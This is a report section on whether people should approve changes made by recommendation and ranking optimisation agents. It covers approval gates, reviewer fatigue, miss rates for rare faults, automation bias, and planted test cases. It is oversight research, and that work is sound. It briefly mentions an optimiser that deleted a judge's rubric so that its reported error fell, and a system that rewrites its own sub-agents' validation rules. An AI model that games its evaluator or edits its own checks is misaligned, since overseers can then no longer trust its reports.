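The four main arguments for human approval are that an approver may know something that isn't built into the gates, that a trade-off between metrics is a choice of values, that somebody has to be responsible, and that a person can question the gates themselves. One reply to each is that the company could write the missing knowledge, value or rule into a gate.

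### Knowledge that no file records

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform that worked on three recommendation businesses at the Chinese company Tencent for 78 days. When a training job fails, a language model reads the logs, diagnoses the fault and suggests new settings. In the design, an operator then gets a card in the company's chat app and can approve the suggestion, reject it and end the run, or upload different settings. If the model's stated confidence is below 0.4, the operator can't approve the suggestion and has to write the settings.

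Ao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the operator. Some of the model's diagnoses made sense in isolation but broke business rules that the model had no access to. Operators also acted on facts that nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze on changes. The paper doesn't work through a case of either kind, so it's hard to tell how often an operator's knowledge changed the outcome.

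A freeze is easy to write into a gate. Someone enters the dates in a shared calendar, and the release software blocks changes until the freeze ends. Tencent already does something similar with technical knowledge. Engineers list known pitfalls in their documentation, and a simple program has turned these lists into 400 entries for the agents to use. The collection is incomplete because 9 of the platform's 29 instruction files had no such list.

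Written knowledge can make an agent's answers much more accurate. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, tested an agent at Meta on questions about how to operate one of the company's advertising models. With general machine-learning tools, the agent got 16% right. With Meta's specialised instructions and tools as well, it got 68% right, but still missed about a third of the questions.

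Kuaishou's records also suggest that software could make many of the early decisions. *AgentX* sorts the 268 ideas that failed its first review by reason. Only about three of them (1.2%) failed because the hypothesis was weak or the change looked risky or unlikely to work. The rest failed for reasons a program could look up, such as a missing data field, a forbidden setting or an earlier experiment on the same idea. The 1.2% figure understates the need for judgement, because each idea has only one recorded reason and most of the technical reasons take priority. For example, a weak idea that also needed a setting already in use would count only as a setting conflict.

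Writing things down works less well for new facts. Suppose a regulator announces a freeze on Tuesday morning and someone updates the calendar on Thursday morning. An agent that publishes every four hours would make 12 releases in between. An approver who had read the announcement could stop the first one.

The approver has to know the relevant business context, and an engineer may know nothing about next week's campaign. Ao and colleagues had the impression that campaign managers treat the model's suggestion as authoritative, while engineers treat it as a hypothesis to edit. They present this as an anecdote, but if it is right, the people who know the most about the business may be the least likely to use that knowledge to challenge the model's suggestions.

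Software can also find facts that the operator doesn't know. Before one training run at Tencent, an automatic check of nine data sources found three problems the operator was unaware of: one table was in a different database than planned, another had no data for the chosen date, and a third had no data for January. Without the check, an approver would probably have let training start, and it would have finished without an error and produced a bad model.

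There is little evidence yet on how well the approval cards work. Ao and colleagues tried them for eight days in 16 runs, all started by test users. One card was still unanswered when the trial ended, and the sample was too small to estimate how often people approve suggestions or how long they take to respond.

### Choices between metrics

The policy that GEARS promoted in its published session kept 76% of a simpler policy's gain in Metric 1 and removed a loss in Metric 2. The promoted policy raised Metric 1 by 0.832%, so the simpler one must have raised it by about 1.09%. Meta therefore gave up about 0.26 percentage points of gain in Metric 1 to protect Metric 2.

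A significance test can show that both effects are real, but not whether the trade-off is worthwhile. If the simpler policy would have lowered Metric 2 by 0.10%, avoiding that loss is worthwhile only if a 1% change in Metric 2 matters at least 2.6 times as much as a 1% change in Metric 1. If the loss would have been 0.50%, a 1% change in Metric 2 has to matter only about half as much as a 1% change in Metric 1.

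The person who wrote the request to GEARS had already made part of this choice by asking it to neutralise the loss, but couldn't have known in advance how much of the gain that would give up. Giving up 24% of the gain might be acceptable even if 90% might not be. An approver who sees the figure can reconsider the request.

The company could instead use the request to limit what the agent may give up for an improvement, or set how much a gain on one metric is worth in terms of another. At Kuaishou, *AgentX* does the second by combining several business goals into one score, so that a gain on one can outweigh a small loss on another. A severe loss on a guardrail metric blocks the change, and a moderate one sends it to a person, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough.

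A fixed rate for trading one metric against another has the advantage over an approver of treating the same trade-off the same way every time. But choosing the rate is still a value judgement, and a rate that suits small changes may be absurd for large ones. A music service might accept 0.1% less podcast listening for 0.1% more music listening, but it probably wouldn't give up podcasts altogether to double music listening. A rate also covers only the metrics that someone thought to include.

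One of the Tencent businesses splits the work sensibly between the agent, which calculates the options, and a person, who picks one. Its staff change the weights of items on a payment page about 920 times a month. They can ask the agent what would happen if an item's weight rose from 0.45 to 0.80, or ask for the changes that would earn the most without lowering revenue per impression. In one session, the operator adopted three of the four highest-ranked changes and left out the fourth as a precaution.

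An approver can also check whether the agent followed the request. Yun and colleagues gave GEARS 100 requests with known correct answers, and its first choice was wrong for six of them. The researchers calculated the correct answers with a fixed program, and for requests this precise the same program could check every recommendation without a person.

### Someone to hold responsible

Ao and colleagues keep a record of who approved which change, when, and for which request, as a matter of compliance. Without it, Tencent couldn't trace a later incident to a particular decision, which they consider unacceptable when each business earns millions of yuan a week. They also reject the popular compromise of asking a person only when the model's confidence is low, because even a high-confidence suggestion changes systems that other teams share. They might let the software approve more cases as the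 model's confidence becomes more reliable, but they rule out removing human approval entirely.

A name in a log is useful after an incident, but it doesn't mean the person examined the change. Someone with two hours a week to approve 100 changes has 72 seconds for each. Blaming them for missing a subtle loss in a metric would be unfair and would teach the company little. The log can also be ambiguous. In Tencent's system, if someone answers the same card through two channels, the log keeps both answers but doesn't guarantee their order.

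A company can make someone responsible for a gate instead. Whoever set GEARS's 15% limit on the cohort shift ratio could be accountable for every policy that passes it. GEARS already logs each admission and rejection, so Meta would only have to add an owner's name to each rule. For routine changes, this seems better than rushed approval, because a rule's owner has time to think about it and can fix it when it fails.

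Holding the owner of the rule accountable works less well for large or irreversible changes. If a release causes serious harm, the owner can truthfully say that nobody foresaw the case, whereas an approver would have reviewed that release and could have refused it. A company that wants someone to answer for a particular decision has to give that person the evidence, enough time and the power to say no.

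### Doubts about the gate itself

A gate applies its rule whether or not the rule still makes sense. A person can notice that the metric has stopped measuring what the company wants, or that the limit was a guess. A human audit at NetEase found that AutoLR was accepting new baselines with its noise calibration switched off.

Software can do some of this too. At Tencent, the agent compared the item weights staff had set with those the live system was using. One item's live weight was 67 times lower than the weight staff had set, because a separate system that limits traffic had changed it. A gate that checked only whether the weight in the settings file was within its permitted range would have missed the difference, and so would a person reading the same file.

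Companies can build more checks of this kind, for example by regularly submitting a change they know is bad and confirming that the gate rejects it. Some of Meta's fixes for A-MLE follow this approach. The agent sometimes promoted a model based on a single noisy run, so Gao and colleagues added a rule that automatically repeats the run when the results vary too much. They report that this materially reduced the problem.

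But each new check rests on assumptions, and someone eventually has to decide whether they hold. Approving changes one at a time is a poor way to do this, because the approver sees a candidate that has passed every check, with nothing to suggest that the gate is faulty. The fault is more likely to show up when someone compares the last 40 releases with a holdback group and finds that the expected gains are missing. This is a stronger argument for regular human audits of the gates than for human approval of every change.

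The evidence also supports having a human approve changes to the gates. *AgentX* describes a system that can rewrite the instructions and validation rules of its own sub-agents, one at a time. Software runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, a language model scores the results, and the system accepts the new version if it scores higher and passes a safety check. Over five rounds, the idea-generating agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. The system writes new tasks and scoring criteria for each round, so some of the rise may come from easier tests.

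Some of the proposed rewrites made things worse. In one coding case, the score fell from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. Kuaishou attributes such falls to the language model misdiagnosing the original failure, and relies on comparing the two versions to reject the rewrite. This is a useful safeguard, but the scores it compares also come from a language model. Gate changes are much rarer than configuration changes and affect every later decision, so a company can have a person approve them all.

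### Who decides what in deployed systems

The next table compares six systems. "Not stated" means that the published description doesn't say who has the authority.

| System | Who starts an experiment | Who admits it to live traffic | Who approves full release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLR (NetEase) | The agent, within goals and limits that engineers set | Engineers | People, at a launch review | Engineers can intervene in the offline work; not stated for live tests |
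| YouTube's agents | The agents, from an engineer's research idea | The slow-loop agent | Not stated; engineers review the final metrics | The slow-loop agent; not stated for people |
| GEARS (Meta) | A user's written request starts a search of past results | Not stated; a human review comes before deployment | Not stated | Not stated |
| A-MLE (Meta) | The agent, after an engineer approves the hypothesis and the plan | Not stated; the proposal goes to Meta's standard review | Not stated | An engineer, at the end of each stage |
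| AgentX (Kuaishou) | The agent, after a person approves the idea | The agent | A launch review; members not stated | Software, if live measures become unstable; people review moderate harm |
| RecSys Factory (Tencent) | Operators or engineers, by chat message | An operator, for one business's ranking model | Operators, for item weights; otherwise not stated | An operator, by rejecting a retry |

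The last row partly describes a plan, since only test users had tried the approval cards.

Sortify doesn't fit the table because it has no separate candidates for anyone to approve. Cheng and colleagues explain that people set the goals, constraints and starting ranges once for each market and rarely change them. The agent then publishes new ranking weights about every four hours without human approval. In Shopee's second market, 23 rounds led to one set of weights that raised sales per user by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58% in a seven-day A/B test. Shopee then released it fully.

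The companies agree most about the start of the process, where people choose the goal and the agent does most of the work of turning it into candidates. Their practices differ more in live tests. NetEase has engineers pick every candidate that real users will see, while YouTube and Kuaishou let the agent assign the traffic. By then, Kuaishou's reviewers have approved the idea, but YouTube's engineers may have supplied only the research direction.

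These arrangements may not last. Zhang and colleagues want to extend AutoLR's automation to live tests and release, although their diagram of the full process still includes both human reviews.

Most of the papers give little detail about who can stop a live test, though a reliable way to stop the agent matters more once a company removes human approval. Someone on call should be able to halt the agent without first working out which team owns it.

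### The case for removing the approver

Approval can take longer than the work it controls. Tencent wants operators to answer most cards within about a working day. If each of Sortify's four-hour rounds had to wait another 24 hours for approval, a round would take seven times as long. In Shopee's first market, sales went from 3.6% below the control group to 9.2% above it in seven rounds, which took about a day. With approvals, those rounds would have taken more than eight days. The sales figures come from short, noisy tests, but an agent that has to follow daily changes in demand can't wait a day for each adjustment.

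The same delay matters much less before full release. Adding a day to a seven-day A/B test makes it only 14% longer.

Early approval also takes much more time than late approval because there are more ideas to review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 374 of AgentX's ideas from three weeks would take about 31 hours a week, while reviewing the 10 that qualified for release would take less than one. Kuaishou reduces the time needed for early review by having software shortlist the ideas.

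Kuaishou's comparison with its own engineers is a good argument for running many experiments. Each of the three AgentX workers (separate copies of the agent) ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much extra viewing time per week. The engineers' ideas were about twice as likely to reach release (5.1% against 2.7%), but the agent tried so many more that it still added more viewing time. For YouTube, Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at one to ten hours when done manually and zero with the agents.

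Human review doesn't have to cancel out these gains. In A-MLE, an engineer reviews the hypotheses, the plan, the results and the written proposal. Gao and colleagues still report that the system completed several times as many rounds of work per engineer as the manual process, but don't give the exact figure.

The best candidates for automatic approval are small, reversible changes. Suppose a 15-minute review costs $25, one change in ten is bad, and a bad change on 1% of traffic loses $100 before the software reverses it. The expected loss is $10 per change, so even a reviewer who caught every bad change would cost more than they saved, and a real reviewer would save less because they would miss some. If a bad change would lose $10,000 at full release, the expected loss is $1,000 per change, far more than the cost of the review.

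This calculation treats every change separately. Small losses can add up over many releases, and some harm remains after a rollback. A company can deal with much of this by having a person approve a set of limits instead of each change. The limits would include a range for each setting, a maximum total loss since the last approval, and an expiry date for the permission. The agent could release anything within those limits, and anything outside them would go to a person.

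Sortify already works in roughly this way. Advertisers' returns fell, and none of Shopee's constraints covered them, which shows that an approver should focus on checking for missing constraints. Reviewing each new set of weights might have revealed the problem after a few rounds, but someone who understood advertisers could have asked for the missing constraint before the first round.

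## How well human reviewers catch what the gates miss

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals a week and 10 of them are harmful. The gates stop 8 of the harmful ones and none of the good ones, so a human reviewer sees 92 proposals, 2 of them harmful. A reviewer who catches half the harmful ones lets one through each week. At ten minutes per proposal, the reviewer spends about 15 hours a week to stop one harmful change.

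Better gates make human review less productive. If the gates stopped an average of 9.5 harmful proposals, the reviewer would still need 15 hours a week but would catch only one harmful proposal every four weeks.

Even that assumes the reviewer still catches half, which is optimistic because the harmful changes that get past good gates are the subtle ones. Suppose 7 of the 10 are obvious and 3 are subtle, and the reviewer catches 80% of obvious harm and 30% of subtle harm. A reviewer who saw all ten would catch 65%. But if the gates stop every obvious case and one subtle one, the reviewer will catch only 30% of what remains. The remaining cases are also rare, which makes them easier to miss.

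### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Rarity could have this effect by making people worse at telling targets from other objects, or by making them want more evidence before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), with no clear change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

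A higher threshold for rejecting changes produces more misses but fewer false alarms. For example, a reviewer might miss 10% of harmful changes and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. With the same ability but a higher threshold, the reviewer could miss 35% and wrongly reject only 1.5%. If 2 harmful and 90 good proposals arrive each week, the reviewer would then miss an average of 0.7 harmful changes instead of 0.2, and wrongly reject about 1.3 good ones instead of 9. This is a reasonable trade unless releasing a harmful change does more than about 15 times as much damage as losing a good one. Reviewers therefore need to know roughly how the two harms compare, or they will probably settle on a threshold that just keeps their total number of mistakes low.

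The effect is probably smaller when people review configurations. Volunteers in these experiments often decide within seconds, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. A reviewer with ten minutes and a way to withdraw an approval should make fewer such mistakes. Rarity also doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

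Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people learned after every image whether they were right. Someone who approves a ranking change may not find out for months whether it hurt retention. In the meantime, a canary release that ends without a rollback may feel like confirmation, even though a canary can't detect small losses.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond looking for objects. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which people checked whether two photographs showed the same person, a task closer to comparing a new configuration with an old one. They missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the effect in professionals.

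Each type of harm is also much rarer than harm in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the two harmful proposals a week come in 20 equally common types, each type makes up about 0.11% of what the reviewer sees.

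Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with people who review live configurations. These reviewers probably also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but a company can't estimate how much larger from the laboratory figures.

### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

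Approval forms often make rejecting take more effort than approving. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. It would be better to ask for a sentence of explanation either way.

Reviewers can also check an agent's work diligently and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

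A reviewer of Shopee's Sortify could make the same mistake by checking only that orders had risen and advertising constraints had held. They would also need to check advertisers' returns, which had no constraint and were falling. Approval forms could prompt reviewers to state which result would show that the change is harmful and whether anyone has looked for it.

A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate, which a company measuring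 only review time and reviewers' satisfaction would have missed.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

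The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than today's. Many also let people overrule the AI in either direction, whereas a reviewer who comes after the gates can usually only reject changes. Adding such a reviewer can't directly increase the number of harmful releases, but it can slow releases and block good changes. It can also do harm indirectly if engineers loosen a gate because they expect the reviewer to catch whatever gets through.

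Green (2022) makes a similar criticism of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to the summary in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Green argues that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. A company should therefore have evidence that its reviewers catch harmful changes before it uses human review to justify a riskier release process.

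The meta-analysis suggests using reviewers where they are likely to do better than the gates. An engineer is unlikely to calculate a confidence interval better than software does, but may know that the test ran during a strike.

### What approval rates show

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Much less is known about how well people do this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on the subject is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

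Some of the best field data comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so some users have largely stopped reviewing commands. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

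A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show careless reviewing. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect reviewer would approve 90 of the 92 proposals, or 98%, but so would someone who rejected two at random. To tell the two apart, the company has to know which proposals were harmful.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

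Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The commands were also much quicker to read than a proposal for a new ranking policy. Even so, the testers' very low detection rate is a warning about frequent, routine approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

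### When the reviewer and the gate make the same mistakes

Anthropic reports that in the same experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or 5%. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

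If the reviewer in the opening example also caught only 5% of the harmful changes that passed the gates, the company would need about 150 hours of review to catch one. Ten minutes of careful reading should do better than a glance at a command, but the relevant catch rate is the one for harmful changes the gates missed, which will usually be lower than the rate for harmful changes in general.

Errors become even more closely linked when the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and the gate's numbers. When Wahi's optimiser deleted the judge's rubric, a summary would have accurately reported a lower average error. A second reader would have been no more likely than the first to spot the fault, but anyone who opened a few of the judge's answers would have noticed that they contained no ratings.

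The written rationale that GEARS can prepare for reviewers has a similar weakness. It may explain clearly why a policy should work, but it draws on the same experiment that produced the policy, so if the experiment is misleading, the explanation will be too.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives an example of a person adding independent evidence. A team of AI agents chose which X-ray measurements to take while a human scientist followed the results. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs. The scientist noticed from plots that the measurements had drifted towards a hexagonal structure instead of the layered one, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how they collected data. The scientist rarely fixed anything directly but could judge whether the results made physical sense.

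A reviewer of a feed could similarly compare the old and new feeds for 20 randomly chosen users. If one celebrity fills the screen after a single click, the reviewer can see the problem without a metric. The comparison won't reveal a 0.05% fall in retention, which software is much better at detecting.

The reviewer also needs to know how the agent arrived at the proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people should supervise the work as it happens. Watching an agent run hundreds of offline tests would waste reviewers' time, but a short record of how many changes it tried would be useful. The testing platform should produce this record so that it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

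### Fewer reviews and more time for each

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose sending a decision to a person if it meets any of three conditions:

- **There are few precedents.** The company has faced the same situation fewer than a set number of times.
- **Past decisions varied.** They measure this with entropy, which is close to zero if people nearly always chose the same action and higher if they chose several. With two options, a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and an even split has 1 bit.
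- **A lot of money is at stake.** The average value of such cases is above a limit.

For an optimisation agent, a company should add whether it can undo the change.

Pal and Bhattacharya also give a formula for the cost:

total cost = automatic cost × number of decisions + (human cost − automatic cost) × number sent to a person

If an automatic decision costs $1 and a human one costs $50, sending 15 of the 92 proposals to a person and deciding the rest automatically costs $827 a week, compared with $4,600 for having a person review them all.

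The saving is worthwhile only if the rule finds the harmful changes. The next table assumes that a reviewer catches 50% of them when given ten minutes per proposal and 70% when given twenty.

| Arrangement | Review hours a week | Harmful changes released a week |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2 |
| Review all 92 | 15 | 1 |
| Review 15, chosen by a rule that finds three-quarters of the harmful ones | 5 | 0.95 |
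| Review 15, chosen at random | 5 | 1.8 |

A good rule for choosing which decisions to send to a person achieves about the same result as reviewing everything, in a third of the time. A rule that is no better than chance wastes most of the reviewer's effort. Pal and Bhattacharya developed their rule on the purchasing records of a multinational company, where most decisions have many precedents. Their test can't show whether human review works, because it counts every decision sent to a person as correct and would give a perfect score to a rule that sent everything to people.

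People already decide informally which of an agent's actions to review. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle permissions for all his own coding, but reviews each of the agent's comments on other people's code before it goes out. Requiring approval for configuration changes that affect other teams would also be sensible.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse a change and enough time to use it. If a reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline, the current configuration should stay in place. A manager who wants to overrule a rejection should have to sign the release, and reviewers shouldn't have targets for how many changes they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that how strong automation bias is seems to depend on the task, the interface design and accountability, so these arrangements may affect the quality of the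 review.

### Random audits and planted cases

In the third row of the table, 77 changes a week go live without review. Audits can show whether the company was right to let them through. An auditor might spend an hour on each of five changes, chosen at random so that nobody can predict which ones.

Audits take a long time to measure how often rare harms occur. If five audits a week for 24 weeks, 120 in total, find no harmful changes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or almost two of the 77 changes each week. Audits are much better at finding a fault that affects many changes at once, such as a noise check that someone has switched off.

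Planting known faults among the changes sent for review shows how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has used the same method for years, with software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier study of seven possible remedies, described in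 *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, also found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped but increased false alarms.

The benefit was greatest for targets similar to the planted ones. People who had to look for both Ts and Os improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Planting changes that cause an obvious crash would therefore do little to help reviewers notice a slow loss of advertisers. The best planted cases are probably past changes that passed every gate and later proved harmful, with the details altered so that reviewers don't recognise them.

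Planting enough cases to change what reviewers expect would take a lot of reviewers' time. Scattering the 50 practice displays among the others raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the opening example, the company would have to add 28 harmful proposals to the 92 real ones, which would take almost five more hours a week. Five planted cases a week would take only 50 minutes and would still let the company estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about 10 percentage points after 20 weeks. The release software must block planted changes even if a reviewer approves them.

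### READY: testing the reviewer and the agent together

READY is a method from the AI company Scale AI for deciding how much human review an agent needs. Chatrath and colleagues treat the agent, the reviewer and the rule that divides the work between them as one system and ask whether that system is reliable enough.

They demonstrate it on 750 clinical audits. In each, an agent reads a patient's records, answers a question such as whether a hospital patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. The rule accepts the answer if the confidence is at or above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is

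reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

Suppose the rule accepts 70% of cases and the agent is right on 84% of those. If the reviewer gets 90% of the others right, overall reliability is 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 86%.

READY uses half the cases to choose the threshold that needs the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. The margin is there because the chosen threshold may look good partly by luck. READY then freezes the threshold and applies it to the other 375 cases. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target, here 76%.

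Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents. The next table shows five of them. The first column of figures comes from the half used to choose the threshold, and the others come from the held-out half.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success rate needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
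| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Even 100% isn't enough |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but the rule has to send the clinician a third more cases from GPT-5.4 to catch the same number of errors. This is because GPT-5.4's stated confidence is a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong.

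GLM-5.2 shows why the held-out test matters. Its estimated reliability is just above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate is well below it. Better reviewers couldn't fix this because they see only about a tenth of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen rules qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% without it.

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified under the formal test. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified only because the rule sent every case to a person for review.

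The main weakness of the demonstration is that no clinician reviewed anything. Chatrath and colleagues openly assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The last column shows the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each agent would still qualify. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, the agent with Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but the one with GPT-5.4 would not. When the researchers lowered the assumed accuracy to 80% and chose the thresholds again, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to 76%.

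A single assumed rate may also be too simple. Reviewers see the cases the agent was least sure about, which are probably harder than average. A reviewer's success rate could also fall during a long session, as it did for Anthropic's testers. A company could plant cases to measure the rate and its margin of error, then use both in the formula.

Adapting READY to an optimisation agent requires a different target. Approving all 92 proposals in the opening example would be correct 97.8% of the time. A reviewer who caught one of the two harmful changes but wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones would be correct only 94% of the time, so review would appear to make the system worse. The company should instead limit harmful releases, weighted by how much damage they do. READY has an optional limit on losses that allows for this, but Chatrath and colleagues don't test that limit in the clinical example.

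The company would also need about 300 held-out releases, with no harmful ones among them, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released changes are harmful. An agent that releases 90 changes a week could produce that many in less than a month, but finding out whether any were harmful could take much longer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias and by overriding or stopping the system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for these systems. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III,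 such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Annex III does not list tuning a video feed, a shop's product ranking or a database's speed, so many optimisation agents fall outside Article 14. Coverage depends more on a system's purpose than on its technique, so Article 14 could cover an agent that tunes how an employer ranks job applicants, or one that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid.
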